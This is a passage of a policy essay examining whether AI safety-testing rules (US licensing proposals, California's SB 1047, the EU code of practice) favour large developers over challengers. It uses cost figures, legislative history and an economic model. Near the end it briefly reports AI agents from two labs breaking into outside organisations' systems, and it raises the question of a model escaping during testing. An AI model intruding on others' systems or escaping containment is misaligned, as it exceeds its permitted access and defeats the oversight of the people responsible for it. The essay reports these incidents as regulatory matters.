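Delay would have caused most of the difference in cost between large and small developers. At late-2023 chip rental prices, a $2 million testing programme would have added less than 0.5% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. But if the agency had taken six months, about as long as OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, a newcomer with no other product and a staff costing $5 million a month would have spent $30 million while it waited.

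The licensing requirement might not have applied to the most important rivals. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, well below the suggested threshold. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. The capability threshold that Altman preferred could have covered both models, but only if the tests had classed them as dangerous.

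The companies' positions support the critics more here than in the case of toy testing. Mattel sought a cheaper way to comply, whereas OpenAI asked for the expensive provisions themselves. But OpenAI also asked for an exemption that would have spared most challengers, and not all large companies agreed with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also proposed licences, but IBM's witness at the 2023 hearing opposed a new agency, and Google told the Commerce Department that June that it preferred to rely on existing regulators.

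The United States did not adopt licensing, so there is no effect on competition to measure. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. The executive order that President Biden signed the following month required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety-test results, but did not make them wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

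## California's SB 1047

Congress did not enact licensing, but in February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a testing bill in California, SB 1047. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

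Critics warned that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI companies, but most of those companies opposed it. Legislators amended the bill several times, so an objection that was valid in April might not have applied by August.

### What each version required

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The 20 March version would have required developers to decide, before training a large model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". They could make one if they could reasonably rule out that the finished model would have a dangerous capability or come close to having one.

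On 16 April the California Legislature renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and other groups objected that only the terminology had changed. They were nearly right, since the definition stayed the same. A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected its model to score below an existing safe or exempt model on every relevant benchmark. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

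A developer that couldn't claim the exemption could still train its model, but first it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify which tests, and which results, would rule out a dangerous capability. It also had to explain how outside experts would fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new data, to try to bring out such a capability. The developer had to run the tests after training, and the exemption applied if the model passed. Otherwise, the developer had to add safeguards before release and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

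The bill let a developer without a positive determination train a model under its protocol and test it afterwards. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, misread this when it told legislators that the March text required a determination before training could begin. It repeated the mistake later when it called the exemption a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train the model until it knew.

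In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption. The committee thought it confusing to ask developers to certify a model that didn't exist yet, and saw little sense in exempting some of the models that the bill treated as inherently risky. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks. The committee also added a requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. This requirement would have worked much like a licensing regime, with a private auditor making the decision, although the committee insisted that the bill didn't create one.

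The Assembly Appropriations Committee softened the bill again in mid-August. It dropped plans for the Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have issued guidance and accredited auditors, and gave some of its powers to the existing Government Operations Agency. It also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Audits would begin earlier, in 2026, but a developer would no longer need an auditor's certificate to release a model.

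| Provision | 16 April | June, after the committee's changes | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same as in June |
| Exemption for models that seem safe | Yes | No | No |
| What a protocol had to provide | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
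| What a developer had to be able to shut down | Every copy in the possession of "a person" | The model, and any derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
| Perjury for false certification | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the final text, a developer had to publish its safety protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, before it began training. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Within 30 days after release, it had to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. No official had to approve the release. The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of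 the computing used in training, and for later violations 30%.

### How legislators drew the lines

The April text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024, so as algorithms improved, it would have covered models that cost less and less to train. If a start-up could match such a model with 10^25 operations, a $2 million testing programme would add 14% to the cost of its training run. Critics who said the bill would burden start-ups were right about this version.

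By 5 June legislators had deleted the performance clause and added a second condition, that the computing must cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027 officials could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would rise with inflation.

The bill's $100 million cost threshold solved most of the problem Ball describes with fixed thresholds. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would stop covering it. On H100 chips, that would happen when the rental price fell to about $1.44 per chip-hour, and the cheapest contracts in October 2025 were already at $1.45. But this could leave dangerous models uncovered, and the Assembly committee acknowledged that only a new law could cover them again.

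Legislators found it harder to decide when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it. Under the April version, the original developer stayed responsible however much others changed the model. The 5 June version moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used in the original training. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are close for the smallest covered model, trained with 10^26 operations, because 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, 25% is 2.5 × 10^26, so the fixed threshold would have made a fine-tuner responsible after using far less computing power.

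In August legislators added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. This would have made no difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million on H100s at $2 an hour. The minimum would have mattered only once the price fell below 50 cents an hour.

### Start-ups, universities and open-weight developers

Most start-ups would have had no duties under the final bill. A company that built an app on someone else's model, or fine-tuned one below the bill's threshold, did not count as its developer. NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, pointed out in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised money since 2020. Very few of them could have spent $100 million on computing for a single model.

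A start-up that crossed the bill's threshold would have had the same duties as Google, because the bill contained no exemption based on a company's age, staff or revenue. For a company spending just over $100 million on computing, a $2 million testing programme would add slightly less than 2% to that spending. The cost of liability is harder to estimate. One lawsuit after a disaster could ruin a young company, while Google would survive it. Investors might worry about this even if they thought a disaster was very unlikely.

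SB 1047 was less likely to cover universities. Its definition of a "person" covered companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so it probably left out the public University of California. Stanford, a private university, fell within the definition but was very unlikely to spend $100 million on one training run. The bill also required operators of computing clusters the size of about 100,000 H100s or larger to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Academics stood to benefit from the bill's plan for a public cluster called CalCompute, if the legislature later funded it.

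The duties would have been hardest on a developer such as Meta, which publishes its models' parameters. In June the Assembly committee's staff thought the most advanced models used about a tenth of the threshold's computing power. A month later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and the bill would have covered a successor that used only 2.6 times as much computing power.

Before releasing such a successor, Meta would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would enable a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with their safeguards removed. Meta can't monitor or withdraw a model once it is published, so it would have had to judge before release what others might do with it.

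The Assembly committee said it was not clear that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across the range of fine-tuning the bill covered. The original developer would have been responsible for the model until someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power of the smallest covered training run. Yet OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens begins to change a model's behaviour. That is one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI had trained GPT-4, according to leaked figures the committee cited. The committee hoped that later regulations would correct the threshold.

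The reasonable care standard did not require developers to guarantee safety. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill also excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Meta could have defended itself by showing that it had removed the safeguards in its own tests and found nothing dangerous. But if the tests had found something dangerous, Meta would probably have had to keep the parameters private, while a closed developer might still have sold access to the same model behind safeguards.

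The final definition of a derivative also had an apparent drafting error. Read literally, it excluded any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would be almost every fine-tuned copy. Meta could not have relied on this gap, because the bill elsewhere required developers to assess the risks of any later modification, including fine-tuning, and a court might well have held the original developer responsible for those copies.

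### How critics said the bill would help large companies

The best-known statement of the accusation is a letter to Wiener from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), dated 2 August. The firm argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, whereas start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. It said the certification rules would therefore increase concentration and handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech." More than 130 start-up founders made similar complaints in a letter organised by the investor Y Combinator, according to LAist.

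Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated how many companies the bill would reach. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the duties applied only to developers, and the definition of a developer excluded people whose fine-tuning fell below the bill's threshold. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign that the bill would soon cover many more. That figure applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model was known to exist. The firm's claim that a start-up can spend $100 million on training was better supported, since several companies in its own portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training.

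The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose backers have included Google and Amazon, raised another way the bill might entrench incumbents. The early texts placed nearly all the duties on companies that trained a model from scratch and very few on those that adapted an existing one. The group told the Assembly committee that newcomers would therefore build on the largest companies' models instead of competing with them. This could well have happened under the April text. Once the $100 million condition was in place, the argument applied only to newcomers planning a training run that expensive, and a company able to pay for one would be very unlikely to abandon it to save $2 million on tests.

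The most convincing criticism concerned open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported from a Y Combinator meeting that Wiener attended that critics feared liability would stop Meta from publishing its models. Many start-ups use these models because they can't afford to train their own. If Meta had stopped, they would have had to buy access from a few closed developers, even though the bill imposed no duties on the start-ups themselves.

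Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist of Google Cloud's AI division, made this argument on behalf of universities. In Fortune that August, she wrote that the bill would harm academic research, which depends on open models, and that people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Two weeks later, the legislature addressed her concern about shutdowns by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls, but it did not resolve her concern about the supply of open models. Li had also co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

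Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who in 2023 had accused large developers of seeking regulatory capture, opposed the bill. Ng argued that the law should regulate harmful applications of AI instead of the underlying technology. LeCun, still at Meta, said that making developers liable for other people's misuse would end open releases. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI about the bill's risks and benefits for open development. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still warned that the bill could cement the dominance of large firms and give them influence over their regulators.

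The final text partly guarded against that influence by creating a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the threshold. One seat was for the AI industry and one was for the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

### Who wanted the bill

These critics mostly argued that the bill would help large companies, not that large companies wrote it or wanted it. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill. LeCun blamed the bill on a few think tanks and their belief in existential risk, not on Meta's competitors.

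There is little evidence that large developers were behind SB 1047. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly committee's June list of supporters contained dozens of safety organisations, small AI companies and community groups, but no large AI developer. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill in August, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill in California* (2024).

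Meta, Microsoft and Google opposed the bill and sent legislators lengthy letters, Local News Matters (2024) reported. Meta's complaint was the most specific. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes a five-page letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected that the bill required meeting standards that didn't exist and imposed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers.

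OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments. It supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that national security and competition with China made frontier AI a federal matter, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. The letter did not object to the cost of testing. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, which would have been much stricter than anything in the final bill. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is consistent with that request, but no federal testing law was close to passing, so in practice its position meant no mandatory tests.

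When every serious competitor can afford to comply, the theory of fixed costs predicts that the largest developers will oppose a bill like this, as they did. Their opposition doesn't prove that the bill would have harmed them more than their rivals.

Elon Musk was the main exception. He wrote on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, adding that he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. Musk owned xAI, which was building a very large training cluster and would soon have had models covered by the bill. He was also suing OpenAI, so critics could suspect him of wanting to hurt a competitor. But xAI was a young company with few customers, so the fixed cost of testing would have been higher relative to sales for xAI than for OpenAI or Google. His endorsement came after legislators had finished most of their work on the bill.

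### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic was the only large developer that visibly influenced the bill's text. In July, it told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as written, but would if the committee made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024).

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Let each company decide what its protocol contains | Kept a list of required contents, including a testing procedure |
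| Allow enforcement before any harm only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent danger | Limited most fines to actual harm or imminent danger, but let the attorney general seek a court order at any time |
| Stop requiring fully reproducible test plans before training | Moved the requirement to records of completed tests, kept where reasonably possible |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some powers to another agency |
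| Let officials raise the threshold for covered models | Let officials change the number of operations in either direction |
| Make a fine-tuner responsible only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Set the minimum at $10 million, and kept the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Require companies to publish their protocols | Required it |

Nearly all these changes would have lightened the testing duties. Under Anthropic's plan, the state could not have told a company which tests to run or how strict to make them. A company with a defective protocol would have been more likely to face liability, but only after a catastrophe. The legislature kept heavier testing duties than Anthropic wanted.

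Several of the requests would also have helped Anthropic's rivals. Raising the threshold would have exempted some rivals from the law. Under the fine-tuning proposal, a start-up could have spent up to $100 million adapting a billion-dollar model without becoming responsible for it. A company that wanted to use the bill against smaller competitors would presumably have asked for a lower threshold and mandatory tests of the kind it already ran well.

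Anthropic's request for a duty to publish is the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a policy, so the duty would have added almost no burden. It also wanted courts to compare a company's protocol with best practice after a disaster, and it was among the few companies defining best practice. This resembles the congressional staffer's suspicion that large companies want their own habits written into law. But the June text had already required officials to include a comparison with other developers in model jury instructions, so that idea did not originate with Anthropic.

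Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. It described the amended bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden and noted that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones. It was still concerned about the audit rules, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days.

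Anthropic's letter favoured the bill with reservations but did not formally endorse it. A year later, when the company endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the 2024 effort. It seems to have accepted the testing rules to get a law that it otherwise liked.

### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

Critics also accused Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest. The center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models and launched publicly in July 2024. Opponents said he was promoting a law that would require developers to buy the kind of service his company offered.

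Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares in Gray Swan. He said he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their AI investments.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest while he held shares in Gray Swan, and critics were right to point it out. Compulsory audits create demand for auditors, just as the toy safety law created demand for laboratories. There is less reason to think that the conflict explains the bill. The April text made outside audits optional, and the Assembly committee listed compulsory audits among its own amendments, although the sponsors may have encouraged them. Hendrycks had also campaigned on AI risk well before Gray Swan existed. He also advised xAI, for a salary of one dollar and no shares.

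Even at its worst, this self-interest would have differed from the kind alleged in the moat accusation. An evaluation company gains when every developer has to pay for tests, regardless of how that affects competition among developers. If anything, it would benefit from having more developers, because each one is a customer.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. On 28 August, as the Assembly voted, eight technology and business organisations asked Newsom to veto it. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signatories, including the R Street Institute, the think tank that had explained incumbents' motive for seeking regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, although several of their employers opposed it.

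Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

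Newsom complained that the bill would leave small developers alone, which is almost the reverse of the moat argument and of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that it would burden them. A law that satisfied him might have required tests from companies with training budgets of $5 million or $10 million, for which thorough testing could cost 20% to 40% as much as training. Legislators could reduce that burden by requiring only cheap automated tests of most small models, but neither the bill nor the veto message proposed this.

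Newsom had a reasonable point about safety. Less than four months after his veto, DeepSeek released R1, having trained the underlying model with about a thirtieth of the computing power in the bill's threshold. Computing power was evidently becoming a worse guide to capability. Still, a law that misses some dangerous models can be better than no law, and the bill would have let officials lower the computing threshold starting in 2027, though not the $100 million minimum.

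After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a different approach. The group's report became the basis for SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

### Applying the four tests

The final bill would have cost smaller developers proportionally more, but testing costs of about 2% of the cost of a training run would not have driven many of them out of the market. The maximum fines rose with the cost of computing, so unlike fixed testing costs, they would not have been proportionally larger for smaller developers. The April version was much worse for small companies because it set no minimum training cost and would have covered cheaper models as algorithms improved. The final bill might still have cost start-ups more than testing alone, mainly because of legal fees and fear of liability.

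SB 1047 would have covered some of the rivals that hold down the leaders' prices. A well-funded laboratory such as xAI would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements, and Meta would have had the hardest time complying. If Meta had stopped publishing its most powerful models, OpenAI and Google would have faced less competition from free alternatives. But DeepSeek's models would have fallen below the bill's threshold, and Meta could have kept publishing models below it too. Customers would still have had good open-weight models to switch to, at least for work that did not need the most powerful ones.

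The companies' positions are the strongest evidence against regulatory capture. OpenAI and Google, which stood to gain most from restrictions on Meta, opposed the bill. Anthropic worked to remove its most expensive provisions, and the one clear supporter among the owners of large developers ran a challenger. The industry's influence mostly weakened the bill, and if that counts as capture, it is the opposite of using regulation to keep out competitors.

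Because Newsom vetoed the bill, there are no effects on competition to measure.

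## The EU code of practice and standards set by the leading firms

SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its peers. The European Union went further and made the state of the art, meaning the forefront of the field, its standard for testing. A developer that keeps using last year's tests can then fall short because a competitor has invented a better test.

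The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to the most advanced capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details in a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, including Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 paper on licensing frontier models.

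Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, although by the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof. A company that refuses must find another way to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### Who has to test

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is about $14 million worth of computing and a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The rule applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and open-weight models are not exempt.

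The experts who drafted the chapter worried that this threshold would soon cover too many companies. They wrote the rules for only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. The drafters urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

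### What the code requires

Signatories must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. The code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice." It defines best practice as what developers of models with systemic risk accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce those risks.

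A developer must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could, for example by giving it tools, more computing power per attempt, or further training. The developer must also check whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Testers need suitable qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and enough computing power to repeat their runs. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

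Independent evaluators must also test the model before release. A developer can skip this step if it starts looking early and finds no qualified evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. No official has to approve the release, but the developer must send the AI Office a risk report by the time the model goes on the market. If it provides an interim report, it may send the full version up to 15 business days later.

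The code makes some concessions to small and medium-sized firms and to "small mid-caps", which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 750 staff and limited sales or assets.

| Duty | General rule | Concession to smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Full detail | Less detail, to reflect their size and capacity |
| Board oversight | A committee or independent body | One board member can be responsible |
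| Outside evaluators | The developer finds and equips them | The AI Office may offer support or resources |
| Quality of the tests | At least state of the art | None |

These concessions mainly reduce paperwork and management costs. The saving could still be meaningful, since risk reports are among the larger expenses of testing. But a small firm above the threshold still has to run tests of the same quality as Google's. The preamble allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, which should help developers of weaker models, whatever their size.

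### Relief for models like those already assessed

A developer can avoid much of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or gone on the market before the code was published. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known feature that makes it materially more dangerous. The developer then doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release, offer them free access afterwards, or update the risk report every six months.

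However, the developer must know the reference model well. The code assumes this if the developer made the model itself. To use another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters. OpenAI can compare a small new model with one of its older ones, but a newcomer has no older models and is unlikely to get OpenAI's parameters. The newcomer might be able to use a well-documented open-weight model instead.

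The relief therefore favours companies that already have several assessed models. A newcomer might have to pay for a full assessment of a model weaker than dozens already on sale. The AI Office could reduce this advantage by helping newcomers get access to a suitable reference model, much as the toy regulator let manufacturers rely on their suppliers' component tests.

### How one company's test can bind the others

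The largest developers have the most money, computing power and staff for inventing tests. A better method from one of them can advance the forefront of research, and it also becomes best practice once the developer's peers accept it. Every covered developer then needs a test at least as good. The change can also affect models already on sale, because the code includes a material improvement in evaluation methods among its example reasons to update a risk report.

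The code lists human trials among its examples of evaluation methods but does not require them for every model. If the leading developers began running one for each major release, a regulator might come to expect the same from all developers. That would raise the estimated cost of testing a model from about 11% to 24% of the computing cost of the smallest covered training run.

Company practice has already influenced how people interpret the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on a survey of frontier developers' published safety policies. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's rules on outside testing with the practice of eight large developers. Both are sensible ways to interpret an abstract standard, but they make the leading companies'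 habits the natural point of reference.

The leaders don't fully control the standard. Government institutes, universities and nonprofits also invent tests, and the code's definition refers to research in general. The preamble encourages developers to share methods and infrastructure. It also treats a cheaper method that achieves equal or better safety as an advance in the state of the art, so a challenger that found one could lower the cost of compliance for everyone.

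A moving standard also makes sense for safety. A law that required the older biology benchmarks would have become nearly useless once models outscored the experts. The drafters suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, which would make changes more predictable, but tests can become outdated much faster.

### Puller's model

Would a leading developer want to reveal a better test? *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a similar problem in environmental regulation as a four-stage game. A regulator announces a standard, and each firm then decides how much to spend on making compliance cheaper. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard to maximise public welfare. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

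A firm that finds a cheaper way to comply gives the regulator a reason to demand more. Puller calls the resulting increase in the firm's own costs the ratchet effect, and it discourages innovation. But the stricter standard also raises competitors' costs, which encourages innovation. A firm keeps innovating until the gain from a little more equals the loss:

cost saving + gain from raising rivals' costs = ratchet loss + loss from imitation + research cost

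In AI, the innovation could be a better evaluation or a cheaper way to meet the requirements that follow from it. Firms in Puller's model choose how much to innovate, not whether to reveal what they already know. A developer that already has a better test has paid for the research and can use the test privately. Its decision to reveal the test therefore depends on whether regulators would tighten the standard in response, the effect on rivals, and the risk of imitation.

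The two-firm market from the earlier example shows when each effect dominates. The price is 100 minus total sales. If the firms' costs per unit are c1 and c2, the first firm's profit before fixed costs is

(100 − 2c1 + c2)² / 9

Suppose a stricter standard adds s to the first firm's unit cost and r to its rival's. The expression in brackets changes by r − 2s, so the first firm gains only if r is more than twice s. Otherwise the ratchet effect dominates, and the firm would be better off keeping quiet.

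In a hypothetical market, two firms each start with a unit cost of 20. The first develops a test showing that models need an extra misuse filter on every request. The filter adds 2 to the first firm's unit cost, and the outcome depends on how much it adds to its rival's.

| Rival's cost for the filter | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No new standard | 711 | 711 |
| 2 | 676 | 676 |
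| 3 | 693 | 642 |
| 4 | 711 | 608 |
| 6 | 747 | 544 |

If running the filter costs the rival 6, the first firm profits from revealing the test. If the first firm also publishes the filter's design, and this cuts the rival's cost to 2, both firms lose. In a market of six firms, the leader gains if each rival's costs rise by more than 1.2 times the increase in the leader's own costs. If all six are equally good at complying, a stricter standard reduces every firm's profits.

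Puller's standard raises the cost of each unit sold, whereas an evaluation is mostly a fixed cost. In the earlier market with fixed costs of 600, each firm made a final profit of 111. If a new test costs the leader 40 and its rival 100, the rival still makes 11 and stays, so the leader loses 40. If the test costs the rival 120, the rival can no longer break even, and if it leaves, the leader's profit rises to 960. When a test adds a fixed cost, the ratchet effect dominates until the test is expensive enough to drive a rival out.

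In Puller's calculations, a monopolist facing a regulator that can revise the standard doesn't innovate, and the public gets only 83% of the possible benefit from regulation. With two competing firms, the public gets 99%, because each firm fears that the other will innovate and raise its costs. But if 80% of an innovation leaks to the other firm, neither innovates. Puller cautions that the results are sensitive to the assumptions.

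His regulator also wants to keep the market competitive, so it relaxes the standard if one firm is moderately worse at complying. The code's definition of the state of the art includes no such adjustment, since the forefront of research moves whether or not weaker developers can keep up. The AI Office could still use its discretion when it enforces the rules.

In one of Puller's historical cases, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol in 1991 without revealing that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. An AI developer that promoted a demanding test while keeping the method secret or charging rivals for it would deserve similar suspicion. A developer that published the whole method would give up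 much of its advantage, although rivals might still lack the staff and computing power to use it.

### What companies asked for and who signed

Large US companies mostly asked for a lighter code. In June 2025, the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues* that Big Tech companies were lobbying harder to weaken the EU's rules and wanted the code to be "as simple as possible". The model predicts this when the main rivals can all afford the tests.

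The companies also had good access to the drafters. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers got dedicated workshops while most of the roughly 1,000 participants had much less say. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to 10 in the final chapter. That count is a poor measure of industry's influence, because drafters can merge commitments without dropping the duties in them.

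Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the code. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in a letter asking the EU to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years. The request covered the duties for general-purpose models, so Mistral was seeking relief from the rules as a whole. As a smaller competitor of the US leaders, it had the motive that the moat argument predicts, though many of the other signatories were much larger companies.

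Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. Google had reservations, including a concern that some requirements could expose trade secrets, which in Puller's terms is a concern about imitation. Anthropic, which already had its own safety framework, probably had less to change than most.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. A young challenger therefore accepted the testing duties voluntarily while one of the world's largest technology companies refused them, which would be odd if the duties were mainly meant to hold back challengers. But xAI was unusually well funded, so its choice is weak evidence of how the duties affect smaller laboratories.

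I know of no large developer that publicly asked for the state-of-the-art requirement or the outside evaluators. The leaders may still benefit from both.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. A regulator with few experts may have to learn what the state of the art is from the companies it supervises, which would give the leading firms more influence over the standard.

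The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. That figure is not comparable with the drafters' 5 to 15, because it includes developers whose models don't pose systemic risk.

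The best-known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during the summer. The EU AI Office wrote to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases.

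It is unclear how far these powers reach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. Reported enforcement so far consists of questions and warnings, and the most prominent targets are two of the leading developers.

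### The four tests

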